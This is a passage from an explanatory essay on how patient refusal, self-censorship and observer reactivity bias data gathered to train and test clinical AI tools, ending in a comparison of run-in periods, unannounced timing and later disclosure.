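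More recordings of the same nurses would not reduce this error. The hospital also cannot calculate it from its own data, because it has no recordings of the nurses who refused. If it knew nothing about them, the true average could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. If refusers and consenters worked in the same way, even a high refusal rate would leave the hospital with less data but would not cause this error.

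How many people refuse depends partly on what they are told. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 patients at NYU Langone Health in New York who had already encountered an AI note-taking tool. Given a brief description, 84 (81.6%) consented. When the description also covered the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved, only 57 (55.3%) did.

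If refusers differed from consenters by 10 points in both cases, the error would rise from 1.8 points to 4.5. But fuller disclosure could narrow that gap while raising the refusal rate. The few people who refuse after a brief description may be unusually private, whereas a group that makes up almost half of all patients is likely to be more typical.

These were survey answers, not decisions made in front of a waiting doctor. The patients came from a commercial research app, most had degrees, and they received $30 each. In practice, refusal can be much rarer. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report from Kaiser Permanente in California, covering more than 2.5 million uses, in which fewer than 0.5% of patients refused when clinics used standard notices such as signs or spoken explanations. Some of the patients who didn't refuse were no doubt happy with the tool, but others may have missed the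 sign or felt unable to object. One doctor in the New York study asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?"

Even with a high consent rate, the recordings may not be typical. Of the 103 patients, 35% said they would censor themselves when discussing mental health, 41% when discussing sexual health and 51% when discussing illegal activity. If a patient agrees to be recorded but leaves out her drug use, the consultation still looks complete, and a model trained on it may learn that patients like her don't use drugs.

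Doctors also decide whom to record. Some told Lawrence and colleagues that they relied on a "gut feeling" to guess which patients wouldn't like the tool. One left it off for a patient with a heavy accent because the doctor didn't know whether it would recognise his speech. Keeping the tool secret from patients would not correct this, because the missing patients had not refused to be recorded.

Asking for consent to note-taking and vendor access separately could reduce refusals. About three-quarters of the patients were comfortable with their doctor using the tool, but 59% did not want the vendor to have their data. A hospital that asks for one signature for both will lose people who would have accepted the notes. Lawrence and colleagues also suggest letting patients agree to recording in routine visits but not in mental health appointments. More people would then take part, but the model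 would have few examples of the most sensitive conversations.

The organisation can also look for patterns among those who refuse. If a hospital knows only that refusals are more common on night shifts, it can give the remaining night-shift recordings more weight. This works as long as the night nurses who refuse resemble those who agree.

### Choosing a remedy

According to a World Bank overview, researchers have tried various ways to reduce reactivity in field studies, with mixed results. For silent observation, the main choices are a run-in period, a general notice that withholds the exact times, and disclosure afterwards.

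| Remedy | Self-consciousness | Hiding or deliberate teaching | Can people refuse before recording starts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-in period | Fades if nothing renews it | Continues | Yes |
| General notice without exact times | Spread thinly over a long period | May continue throughout | Yes, if the notice offers an opt-out |
| Disclosure afterwards | Avoided if nobody finds out | Avoided if nobody finds out | No |

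A run-in period suits software that, like the Wi-Fi dispensers, stays in place for months and that nobody has to look at. The hospital should delete the early recordings once it no longer needs them to check whether the effect has faded, because they are data about its staff that it has already decided not to trust.

Withholding the exact times works better for a short test. Nurses would have to be on their best behaviour for twelve months to influence a two-week test at an unknown point in the year, and few people could keep that up. But a worker who is hiding a shortcut may hide it all year.

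Human observers have trouble hiding when they are observing. In *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, hospital staff describe nurses who recognised the hand-hygiene auditors and told colleagues to wash their hands. Student auditors went unnoticed for about a month. In a trial of reminder signs, *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, observers used a cover story and stayed no longer than 15 minutes, because earlier work suggested that staff began to react after that. A silent model avoids this problem because there is no observer to recognise.

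Disclosure afterwards protects the data most completely, but it lets people choose only once the recording is over. Bernstein's students revealed themselves at the end of their month, and the workers took it surprisingly well, with those on one line even applauding. But the students had lived and worked alongside them, and the researchers gave the factory's management nothing that could identify a worker. Nurses who learn that their employer has secretly recorded them may be less forgiving. They may also suspect a hidden test the next time the hospital says there isn't one, which would make later data less reliable.

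For a triage test, the hospital may be able to measure reactivity. Nurses were entering triage levels before anyone proposed the model, just as the dispensers in the hand-hygiene studies kept counting when no auditor was there. An analyst can compare the levels from the months before and after the announcement, allowing for the season and the mix of patients. A sudden rise in urgent levels that fades over three weeks would show how long the run-in should be, while a lasting shift would suggest that waiting won't help. If the levels barely move, the hospital can no longer claim that telling nurses about the next test would spoil it. This comparison won't work for keystrokes or conversations that nobody recorded before the announcement.
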